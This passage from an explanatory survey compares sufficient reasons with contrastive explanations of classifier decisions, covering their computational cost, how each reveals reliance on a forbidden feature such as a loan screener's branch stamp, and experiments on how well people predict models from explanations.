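| {A} | no | contrastive explanation {B, S} |
| {S} | yes | sufficient reason {S} |
| {A, B} | yes | sufficient reason {A, B} |

The search then ends because no minimal hitting sets are left to propose. Ignatiev and colleagues used this method to list every explanation of every decision in six datasets, including ones on credit and criminal reoffending. Each model used 50 small decision trees per class. Listing all the explanations for a decision took between a few dozen and several hundred solver calls on average, and usually no more than a few seconds.

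A short list in one form can correspond to an enormous list in the other. Suppose a screener approves a file only if it passes 30 checks, each of which it can pass with either of two features, and a particular file has both features for every check. To get this file refused, we would have to change both features for one check, so there are 30 contrastive explanations. To guarantee approval, we have to fix one of the two features for each check, so there are 2³⁰ sufficient reasons, or over a billion. The numbers would be reversed if a file had to pass only one of the 30 checks and each check required both features.

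The billion sufficient reasons contain no features missing from the 30 contrastive explanations, but only the contrastive list is short enough for an overseer to read. A program that computes both forms could therefore show whichever list is shorter. The contrastive list isn't always the shorter one, since Ignatiev and colleagues generally found fewer sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations in the six datasets.

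### Decision trees and other readable models

Contrastive explanations have a clear advantage for decision trees, which reach a decision by applying a series of tests to an input. Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can find all the contrastive explanations of a tree's decision in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For every path through the tree that ends in the other decision, the program records which of the input's values would have to change for the input to follow that path. It then discards any set of values that contains a smaller recorded set.

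For example, a tree could implement the loan screener by checking the stamp first, then the income, then the record. One path to refusal requires no stamp and an inadequate income. The other requires no stamp, an adequate income and a record that isn't clean. File 1 differs from the first path on {A, S} and from the second on {B, S}. These sets are its two contrastive explanations.

A tree's decision can't have more contrastive explanations than the tree has paths to the other decision, but it can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. For one image of a handwritten digit, Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. They trained trees on 90 datasets and sampled up to 100 decisions for each tree. These are the medians for five of the datasets.

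| Dataset | Sufficient reasons per decision | Features in a sufficient reason | Contrastive explanations per decision | Features in a contrastive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Contraceptive choice | 20.5 | 11 | 21 | 2 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 14 | 54 | 3 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 7,392,384 | 22 | 61 | 2 |
| Lending | about 459 trillion | 16 | 157 | 3 |

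An overseer might still not want to read 157 explanations of one loan decision, but a program could easily search them for features that look out of place. Audemard and colleagues also give a fast way to find the features that appear in at least one sufficient reason, and those that appear in all of them, without listing the reasons. One image had over 19 million sufficient reasons, but only 94 pixels appeared in at least one of them, and 6 appeared in all of them. A list of 94 pixels is short enough to check for something like a hospital tag.

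A model that looks easy to read may still be hard to explain. A decision list is a series of rules of the form "if this, approve; otherwise, if that, refuse". *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that finding even one sufficient reason for such a list is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every list, and most computer scientists think none exists. In the paper's tests, however, the solvers were very efficient and could usually find every explanation.

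Finding a *smallest* sufficient reason is harder. Audemard and colleagues credit Barceló, Monet and colleagues with proving that it is NP-hard even for decision trees, where deletion quickly finds a sufficient reason that is minimal but not necessarily smallest. The theorem offers another method, because a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations is a smallest sufficient reason. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, note that finding this hitting set is also NP-hard, but often faster than searching for the reason directly.

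### What verification can handle in neural networks

Barceló and colleagues' *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) also compares the two forms for neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. Deciding whether some change to at most *k* features would flip the decision is NP-complete. Such a change may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by running the network on the altered input. Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most *k* features exists belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder. Even checking a proposed reason means showing that no input with the same values for those features gets a different decision.

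Sufficient reasons can take less computation to find in networks with simpler designs. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient reason for such a model with only a logarithmic number of checks, each on a small network. However, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that the problem is again as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ if the small networks can take even a fixed number of features together.

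Worst-case results can be too pessimistic. Marques-Silva argues in a survey that problems of this kind are rarely intractable in practice, and points out that logic solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The results for tree-based models support this view, but those for neural networks are much less encouraging.

Exact explanations are quick to compute for very small networks. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) explained 3,755 decisions by networks with between 273 and 1,121 trainable parameters. A sufficient reason took 0.24 seconds on average, and a contrastive explanation took 0.06 seconds. These explanations covered the whole range of every feature.

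For larger networks, researchers usually settle for a weaker guarantee, which covers only inputs within a small distance of the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) both define sufficiency this way. The largest network in the second paper's experiments has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 non-linear units, and these units are the main reason verification is difficult. For handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its brightness range. Finding a sufficient reason took about four hours per image, and the reason contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. For small colour photographs, it took over seven hours.

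Even after four hours, the program had not shown that any of those 452 pixels mattered. It kept each pixel because the verifier ran out of time before it could prove the pixel unnecessary or find a change that flipped the decision. If such an explanation included a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, the overseer couldn't tell whether the network relied on the tag or the verifier had timed out. The sets are also not known to be minimal, so the theorem can't turn them into contrastive explanations.

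De Palma and colleagues respond by sorting the pixels into three groups. The verifier has proved that the first group can vary without changing the decision, has found a change that flips the decision for each pixel in the second, and has run out of time on the third. The program lets the unresolved pixels vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find changes that flip the decision. On the same network and digits, this took an average of about 74 minutes per image and put an average of 207 pixels in the second group and 249 in the third, but only three images were tested because each one takes so long. An overseer could start with the second group, though changing one of its pixels may flip the decision only if other pixels change too.

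Systems that act repeatedly are harder to explain. Bassan and colleagues studied networks that steer a robot, where each action affects the network's next input. The most direct way to explain a sequence of actions is to verify one large network containing a copy of the original for every step, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers found faster methods that work through the steps one at a time, but these still needed a verifier for each check. As of November 2026, verifiers could not handle state-of-the-art neural networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. Overseers of such networks therefore have to work with approximate explanations, and can't rely on the theorem to fill in what one form leaves out by using the other.

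## What an explained decision reveals about a forbidden feature

An exact explanation of one file can prove that the decision depended on the branch stamp, that it didn't, or that the screener uses the stamp on some other file. The two forms of explanation differ in what they can prove and in how likely they are to show the stamp to an overseer who isn't looking for it. The form that is better at one may be worse at the other.

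### Two tests for a biased decision

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only the input's forbidden features could change the decision. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Their examples of forbidden features include gender and coming from a rich hometown, but the definitions also apply to a spurious feature like the stamp. A biased decision can still be correct. The screener is right to refuse an unstamped file with a bad record, but the refusal is biased because the screener would have approved the same file with a stamp.

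They give a short proof that a decision is biased if and only if each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one forbidden feature.

1. Suppose some sufficient reason contains no forbidden feature. It stays in place however the forbidden features change, so the decision stays the same and is not biased.
2. Suppose the decision is not biased. Then the values of all the permitted features together guarantee it. Removing the unnecessary values from this set leaves a sufficient reason with no forbidden feature.

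*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives an equivalent test, under which a decision is biased if and only if at least one of its contrastive explanations consists entirely of forbidden features. In the paper's example, a lender accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property. Alice is employed but is not male and owns no property, so the lender refuses her. She would have been accepted if she were male, so {gender} is a contrastive explanation, and the refusal is biased if gender is forbidden. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is that she is not male and owns no property, which also includes gender.

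Each test follows from the other because sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are minimal hitting sets of each other. If every sufficient reason contains a forbidden feature, then the set of all forbidden features shares at least one feature with each sufficient reason. That makes it a hitting set, so it contains a minimal one, which is a contrastive explanation made up only of forbidden features. Conversely, if such a contrastive explanation exists, every sufficient reason shares a feature with it and so contains a forbidden feature.

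The sufficient reasons for a biased decision don't all have to contain the same forbidden feature. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His two sufficient reasons are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}, so his admission is biased. Changing only his gender or only his hometown would not have kept him out, but changing both would have. The contrastive explanation that proves the bias is therefore {gender, hometown}, and an overseer who tested one forbidden feature at a time would miss it.

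### What a single explanation proves

An overseer who sees only one explanation of a decision can draw the following conclusions if the explanation is exact and every combination of feature values is possible.

| The explanation | What it proves about this decision | What it proves about the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient reason with no forbidden feature | Unbiased | Nothing |
| Sufficient reason with a forbidden feature | Nothing | Biased |
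| Contrastive explanation with only forbidden features | Biased | Biased |
| Contrastive explanation with forbidden and permitted features | Unbiased if only one feature is forbidden, otherwise nothing | Biased |
| Contrastive explanation with no forbidden feature | Nothing | Nothing |

So one contrastive explanation can prove a decision biased, and one sufficient reason can prove it unbiased. Neither can prove the opposite, except in the special case in the fourth row. For example, {S} is a sufficient reason for approving File 1, which has an adequate income, a clean record and a stamp. The screener would have approved the file without the stamp, but an overseer who reads {S} may think the applicant got the loan because of it.

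Sufficient reasons, though, have an important advantage for finding a forbidden feature that nobody suspects. If a decision is biased, *every* sufficient reason for it contains a forbidden feature, so the overseer will see one whichever reason the program returns. A contrastive explanation of the same decision may contain only permitted features, as {B} does for the refused file that lacks both a clean record and a stamp.

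Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a forbidden feature. The conclusions about the classifier follow from this theorem. An overseer can draw the same conclusion from a contrastive explanation, which also leads directly to an example. For File 1, the set {A, S} is minimal, so making the income inadequate does not change the decision by itself, but removing the stamp as well does. The screener therefore approves the file with an inadequate income, a clean record and a stamp, and refuses the same file without the stamp. The overseer can show this pair to anyone who doubts that the screener uses the stamp.

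A program that finds sufficient reasons by deletion can produce a similar pair. It keeps the stamp in a reason only if it finds an unstamped file that matches the reason's other remaining values but gets a different decision. Adding a stamp to that file restores the original decision.

### When some inputs are impossible

The two tests for a biased decision still work if some inputs can't occur, as long as the program ignores those inputs throughout. Liu and Lorini allow for this, and *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) similarly defines a decision as fair if a fair explanation of it exists, given the constraints.

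The theorem about classifiers is less robust, because Darwiche and Hirth's proof relies on changing the forbidden features of a file, and the changed file may be one that can't occur. If the bank treats it as impossible for a stamped file to fail its criteria, {S} becomes a sufficient reason for approval even in a screener that never uses the stamp. An overseer who took {S} as proof of bias would then raise a false alarm, because changing only the stamp would not change the decision on any possible file.

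### Unbiased decisions by a biased classifier

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the difference between a biased decision and a biased classifier with a more complicated admissions system. It has five features: whether applicants passed the entrance exam (E), are applying for the first time (F), have good grades (G), have work experience (W) and come from a rich hometown (R). Only R is forbidden. Robin has all five features and is admitted, with five sufficient reasons:

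{E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, R, W} and {G, R, W}.

The first two sufficient reasons don't contain R, so Robin's admission is unbiased. The other three do, so the classifier is biased, and some other applicant's result must depend on their hometown. Scott is one such applicant. He differs from Robin only in having applied before, and all four of his sufficient reasons contain R. If he came from a poorer hometown, the college would reject him.

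The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets. Robin has five: {E, G}, {E, R}, {E, W}, {F, R} and {G, W}. Scott has four: {R}, {E, G}, {E, W} and {F, G, W}. If a program picks one explanation, with each equally likely, the chances that it includes the hometown are as follows.

| Applicant | Is the decision biased? | Sufficient reason | Contrastive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
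| Robin | No | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| Scott | Yes | 4 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

One of Scott's contrastive explanations is {R}, the clearest possible evidence of bias, but three times out of four the overseer would see a different explanation and learn nothing about the hometown.

Some decisions reveal nothing about a forbidden feature through either sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations. An applicant who matches Robin but doesn't come from a rich hometown is also admitted, and Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, list only two sufficient reasons for this admission, {E, F, G} and {E, F, W}. Neither includes the hometown, so no contrastive explanation does either. A few explanations that omit the protected features are not enough to show that the classifier ignores them. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) requires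 every protected feature to be globally redundant, which means that it makes no difference to any decision.

### If the overseer already suspects a feature

An overseer can test a particular forbidden feature directly, without waiting for it to appear in an explanation. If the feature has only two values, the overseer can determine whether the decision is biased by running the file again with the other value. If there are several forbidden features, a program can hold all the permitted features fixed and search for a combination of forbidden feature values that changes the decision.

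*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech* (2026) does the equivalent with sufficient reasons. Its model uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person will seek mental health treatment. For each prediction, the program looks for a sufficient reason that leaves out gender. If there isn't one, the prediction is biased. Most predictions were unbiased, but the model was biased because a few predictions were.

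For some classifiers, it is even possible to describe every biased decision at once. Darwiche and Marquis do this with a formula. If Δ is the formula for approval and S is the forbidden feature, the biased approvals are the files that satisfy

Δ ∧ ¬(Δ with S true ∧ Δ with S false).

In words, the screener approves the file as it is but would refuse it if the stamp were added or removed. For the loan screener, Δ is (A ∧ B) ∨ S. Δ is true when S is true and reduces to A ∧ B when S is false, so the formula simplifies to S ∧ ¬(A ∧ B), which describes the three stamped files that the bank would refuse. The corresponding formula for refusals shows that every refusal is biased.

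Darwiche and Marquis also use their formula to answer follow-up questions. In the admissions system, for instance, they find that applicants who fail the exam and get in only because of their hometown must have both good grades and work experience. The calculation is fast if the conditions for both approval and refusal are available in a suitable logical form, but putting them in that form is rarely feasible for a large neural network.

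All these methods require someone to say which features are forbidden. That is easy for gender, which the law already protects, but nobody at the bank has thought of the stamp. Darwiche and Hirth note that a feature may have been unprotected when the classifier was designed. An overseer could likewise forbid the stamp on first seeing it in an explanation. How often each form of explanation includes the stamp matters most to such an overseer.

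### How often each form includes the stamp

This table lists all explanations for the loan screener's eight possible files. The last two columns give the chance that an explanation includes the stamp if the program picks it uniformly at random from all explanations of that form.

| A | B | S | Decision | Biased? | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Stamp in sufficient reason | Stamp in contrastive explanation |
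| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | no | {A, B}, {S} | {A, S}, {B, S} | ½ | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | approve | no | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | approve | yes | {S} | {S} | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | refuse | yes | {B, S} | {B}, {S} | 1 | ½ |
| no | yes | yes | approve | yes | {S} | {S} | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | yes | {A, S} | {A}, {S} | 1 | ½ |
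| no | no | yes | approve | yes | {S} | {S} | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | refuse | yes | {A, S}, {B, S} | {S}, {A, B} | 1 | ½ |
| | | | | | | **Total** | **6.5** | **5.5** |

An overseer who reads one sufficient reason for each file will see the stamp in 6.5 of the 8 cases on average, compared with 5.5 for contrastive explanations. This advantage comes entirely from the three refusals, where sufficient reasons always include the stamp and contrastive explanations include it in 1.5 cases on average. For the five approvals, contrastive explanations do slightly better, with an average of 4 against 3.5. The contrastive form therefore works better for this screener if an overseer is worried about bad loans and so reads only explanations of approvals.

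Reading one explanation of each form would reveal the stamp in seven of the eight cases. The exception is the unstamped file with an adequate income and a clean record, where no explanation of either form mentions the stamp.

For sufficient reasons, the chance in the table is what *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal feature attribution and describes as an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. The first row gives some reason for caution about that description, because the stamp has an attribution of ½ but appears in every contrastive explanation of the same decision.

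### A rule that reverses the order

Now suppose a screener considers a fourth feature, C, and approves any file that has at least one of A, B, C and S. It approves all but one of the 16 possible files.

Any one of the four features guarantees approval, so an approved file with k of them has k sufficient reasons, each containing one feature. Getting the file refused would require removing all k features, so it has one contrastive explanation, which contains all of them. The refused file has none of the features. Its only sufficient reason is that all four are missing, and it has four contrastive explanations, because adding any one feature would get it approved.

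| Type of file | Number of files | Expected cases with S in the sufficient reason | Expected cases with S in the contrastive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S and one other feature | 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 |
| S and two other features | 3 | 3 × ⅓ = 1 | 3 |
| All four features | 1 | ¼ | 1 |
| One or more of A, B and C, but not S | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| No features | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
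| **Total** | **16** | **4.75** | **8.25** |

Contrastive explanations now have a large advantage because of overdetermination. If a file has several features that would each guarantee approval, a sufficient reason needs only one of them and can leave out S, while a contrastive explanation has to remove them all.

Sufficient reasons reveal S more reliably when it matters only together with other features. If the loan screener refuses a file only because both a clean record and a stamp are missing, a sufficient reason has to include both facts, but a contrastive explanation can mention either one alone.

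Which type of explanation reveals S more often depends on how S combines with other features in each decision, not on whether the rule uses "and" or "or". A screener that approves a file only if it has A *and* B *and* C *and* S gives the same totals, 4.75 and 8.25. Its one approval requires all four features jointly, but most of its 15 refusals are overdetermined because more than one required feature is missing. By contrast, when a screener approves a file if exactly one of A and S is present, every decision depends on both features jointly. The sufficient reason then always includes S, and the contrastive explanation includes it half the time.

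These totals support the earlier advice to ask for one explanation of each form. For the two screeners with full tables here, such a pair reveals S whenever any explanation could, though this isn't true of all rules.

### Equal chances are an idealisation

Real programs usually aren't equally likely to choose any minimal explanation. For example, if a program finds explanations by trying to delete features in a random order, the totals for the loan screener rise to about 6.7 for sufficient reasons and 5.7 for contrastive explanations. The gap between them stays the same, and so do the totals for the "any of four" rule.

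A fixed order can matter much more. A program that always tries to delete the stamp first will leave it out of the sufficient reason for every file that meets the bank's criteria, no matter how many it explains. If a decision is biased, the sufficient reason will include the stamp whatever the order.

Redundant features can also distort the chance of getting {S}. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant sufficient reasons. Suppose the loan files record a clean repayment history in three fields that always agree, and the screener accepts any of them. File 1 then has three sufficient reasons that combine the income with one of these fields, and the chance of getting {S} falls from one in two to one in four, even though the screener treats real applicants as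 before. Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding redundant reasons by comparing which inputs each one covers. The contrastive explanations of File 1 would include the stamp in any case.

### How many explained decisions to read

The tables count every possible file once, but an overseer sees some kinds of file much more often than others. Let r be the share of explained decisions whose explanation includes the stamp. If the overseer reads n explanations chosen at random, the chance that none of them includes the stamp is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be at most 0.05, so

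n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

| Share of explanations that include the stamp (r) | Explanations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |

For small shares, n is roughly 3 divided by r.

Suppose the branch still sends in only customers with good incomes and clean records, and 2% of approved files have its stamp. Every contrastive explanation of a stamped file includes the stamp, so r is 2% and the overseer needs to read 149 explanations. If each sufficient reason for a stamped file is equally likely to be given, the stamp appears only half the time, so r is 1% and the overseer needs to read 299.

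Explaining refusals would expose the rule far sooner. One sufficient reason for a refusal is enough, as noted earlier. A contrastive explanation of a refusal includes the stamp half the time, so the overseer would need five such explanations. Overseers who want to know why a system approves things may therefore learn this faster from explanations of its refusals.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The overseer has to choose decisions at random from all those of interest, which rules out reading a week's files in order if the branch sends its paperwork in batches. The screener and the mix of applicants must not change during the check. The explanations have to be exact, and the program's way of choosing among them must not systematically leave out the stamp. The overseer also has to notice the stamp and recognise it as a problem, which would need to be tested in experiments with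 people. If they notice it only half the time, the effective value of r is halved, and they need 299 explanations instead of 149.

An overseer who reads 299 explanations without seeing a forbidden feature can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of explanations include it. But if a bank decides a million applications, thousands of explanations could still include the feature.

### Counting decisions that flip on sensitive features

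*ReasonX* applies the contrastive test to models trained on the Adult Income dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of 1,000 people, the program varied one or two of age, race and sex, kept every other feature fixed, and searched for a change that would reverse the prediction. If such a change exists and those one or two features are forbidden, the prediction is biased.

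The researchers evaluated decision trees of different depths, where depth is the maximum number of tests a tree applies before reaching a decision. They evaluated XGBoost, which combines many trees, only indirectly, by training a single "surrogate" tree to imitate it. They measured the share of predictions that flipped.

| Model | Depth | Age | Race | Sex | Age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
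| Decision tree | 3 | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree | 4 | 8.1% | 0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Decision tree | 5 | 9.5% | 0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 3 | 5.1% | 0% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 4 | 3.9% | 0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 5 | 4.2% | 0% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

In the last column, age, sex or both could change. For the surrogate of depth 3, changing age alone flipped 51 predictions and changing sex alone flipped 69, so changing a single feature flipped at most 120 different predictions. When both could change, 132 flipped. At least 12 people were therefore in Bob's position, where the prediction would flip only if two forbidden features changed together.

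For the decision tree of depth 5, changing sex alone reversed 12% of predictions. Every sufficient reason for those predictions must therefore include sex. If sex is the forbidden feature, an overseer who read one exact sufficient reason for each of 24 random predictions would have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. An overseer who read contrastive explanations instead might never see it, because a program could return one with only permitted features each time.

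*ReasonX* concludes that XGBoost appears less affected than the decision tree, but the evidence is fairly weak. The depth-5 surrogate disagreed with XGBoost on 5.2% of a held-out set of people, which is more than the 4.8% of predictions that flipped when sex was changed. Some of those flips may be the surrogate's errors, and XGBoost may have biases that the surrogate doesn't reproduce. Running XGBoost itself on the altered inputs would show which flips are real.

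Changing race reversed none of the 1,000 predictions, and letting it change along with age or sex made no difference either. But the test holds all the other features fixed and, as *ReasonX* acknowledges, does not account for proxy variables. A model could pass it and still disadvantage people of one race through features correlated with race, as allegedly happened in the student lender's case.

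## Experiments on understanding and predicting a model

Experiments on what people learn from explanations often measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs.

Researchers don't seem to have tested exact sufficient reasons against exact contrastive explanations of the same decisions. They have compared approximations of the two, descriptions of whole decision rules, and sentences written to a template. The more closely a study's materials match the definitions of the two forms, the more we can learn about them from its results.

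### Predicting a classifier's outputs

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first simulatability tests that isolated the effect of the explanations. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests in total. One neural network used tabular data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, and another classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or not.

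In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The network was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the network's prediction for it and an altered version of the input, and predicted the network's output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

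Anchors provided the sufficient reasons. The contrastive method, which Hase and Bansal call "decision boundary", sampled altered inputs and picked the one that flipped the prediction with the fewest changes. It then showed the steps from the original to the altered input. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

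| Data or test | Accuracy before explanations | Change with anchors | Change with decision boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabular data | 70.7% | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Text | 62.7% | +1.7 ± 9.4 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Forward test | 69.7% | +0.9 ± 10.5 | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and the intervals are so wide that either method could have helped by ten points or done slight harm. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer either form. LIME, which gives each feature a weight, produced the clearest gain, raising accuracy on tabular data by 11.3 points.

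Neither method fully matches its definition. The decision-boundary program found the fewest changes only among the inputs it sampled, so a smaller change might have been enough. Anchors only have to preserve the prediction with high probability. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original anchors experiments on three datasets and found, in all three, pairs of anchors for opposite predictions that a single input could satisfy. At least one anchor in each pair can't be a sufficient reason, because the model can't give that input both predictions.

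One item that students found hard shows a problem that exact explanations would share. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor no longer applied, because it only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet". The decision-boundary explanation described a different altered sentence, and it was hard to tell whether the two altered sentences were alike in the ways that affected the network's output. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students correctly predicted a negative output only 7 times out of 13.

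*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a machine-learning model trained to make the predictions. After 16 training examples, the model was right 82.3% of the time without explanations, 89.2% with anchors and 94.2% with LIME. The students' accuracy on tabular data followed the same order, which suggests that anchors contain usable information and that the students' small gain may have been real. However, the model received an explanation of each case it had to predict, which can reveal the answer, a problem Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to prevent. The simulation also left out the decision-boundary method, so it can't help with the comparison.

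*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that also included anchors. It showed 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, one of six displays explaining a loan model's recommendations. One display charted how the output would change if a single feature varied while the others stayed fixed. Readers can find any one-feature contrastive explanation in such a chart, but not those that require changing two features at once. Average comprehension scores were 23.0 for anchors, 23.9 for the charts and 41.2 for LIME. The test favoured LIME, though, because two of its three questions were about which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or refusal. LIME displays this directly, while readers of the charts have to infer it.

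### Naming a feature and naming its alternative

In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people predicted the verdicts of a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app uses the number of units drunk, the person's weight and gender, how long they have been drinking, and whether their stomach is full. Participants first predicted verdicts for 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then for 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations.

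Three groups received different feedback. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either.

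"Because he drank four units" is not a sufficient reason, though it sounds like one, because a heavier person might drink four units and stay under the limit. The researchers had picked the feature because changing it alone would reverse the verdict. By the formal definition, both groups therefore received the same contrastive explanation, {units}, and the counterfactual group also learned a new value that would have reversed the verdict. The experiment thus compares a contrastive explanation with and without the new value, and the 2.2-point difference may be due to chance. For a yes-or-no feature like the branch stamp, the two explanations would give the same information, since the feature has only one other value.

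Participants were more accurate on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which each have two values, than on questions about units, weight or duration. They improved with practice only on the two-valued features. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer who needs to learn what a stamp does, but the improvement didn't depend on the type of explanation.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021) compared contrastive rules with contrastive examples in a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. As Warren and colleagues report, people predicted the app's advice no better with either kind of explanation than with none, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The rules did help people identify the feature that had decided the advice, and people who saw them felt they understood the system better. Since both kinds of explanation were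 contrastive, the experiment can't show how sufficient reasons would compare.

Identifying the deciding feature could be more useful to an overseer than predicting the model accurately. Someone who knows that the stamp decided a case can object to it immediately, even if they can't predict what the screener will do with the next file. Their score on a simulatability test would not reflect this.

An early experiment by Lim and colleagues comes closer to comparing the two forms, because it gave separate groups "why" and "why not" explanations, along with other types. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), every type improved performance over no explanation, but "why not" did no better than the others.

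The choice of task may also affect the results. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people took longer and made more mistakes when judging whether a change would alter a recommendation than when predicting the recommendation itself. A contrastive explanation answers the harder question for one change, so a test that only asks people to predict recommendations may miss some of its benefit.

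### A whole rule or only its differences

Miller argued that contrastive explanations are less demanding because they leave out what the fact and the foil share. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested a version of this idea in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), using policies, which are rules that tell an agent what to do in every situation. Their agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid maze. Participants memorised the simple policy of a player called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her.

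A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's move for every position. A contrastive explanation was a tree that gave the agent's move only where it differed from Alice's and marked the other moves as the same as hers. Participants looked at a tree and predicted the agent's move from a marked position. Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered one question for each combination of tree size and explanation type.

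| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | small | 86% | 80% | no significant difference |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | no significant difference |
| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, as one would expect with about 50 answers per cell. Participants did answer faster with complete trees whenever the contrastive tree was large, and they were not significantly faster with contrastive trees even when those were about half the size of the complete ones. They also found the small complete trees easier than the matching contrastive trees, whether the contrastive trees were small or large. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it takes effort to keep Alice's policy in mind. They think contrastive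 trees might do better against much larger complete trees, which would be hard for anyone to follow.

The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they had failed the practice questions twice, so the results may apply only to people who are fairly comfortable with such tasks.

Each path through a complete tree lists conditions that guarantee a move, as a formal sufficient reason does, though some of the conditions may be unnecessary. But the tree explains the whole policy, not just one decision. In the terms of *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the features that a tree uses form a global sufficient reason, a set that fixes the decision for every possible input. For the loan screener, this set is {A, B, S}, which includes the stamp. The contrastive tree compares the policy with another policy rather than looking for a smallest change to an input.

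An overseer might still find a contrastive tree very useful if the intended rule replaced Alice's policy. For the loan screener, the tree would show that it approves stamped files that lack an adequate income or a clean record, and otherwise follows the bank's rule. The overseer would see only the three bad rows of the table. The maze experiment didn't measure how well this would work, because participants weren't asked where the two policies differed or whether the differences were acceptable. But Narayanan and colleagues mention a study by Amitai and Amir in which people were better at choosing the better of two agents when they saw a summary of the agents' disagreements than when they saw a complete summary of each.

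### Deciding on loans with rules or counterfactuals

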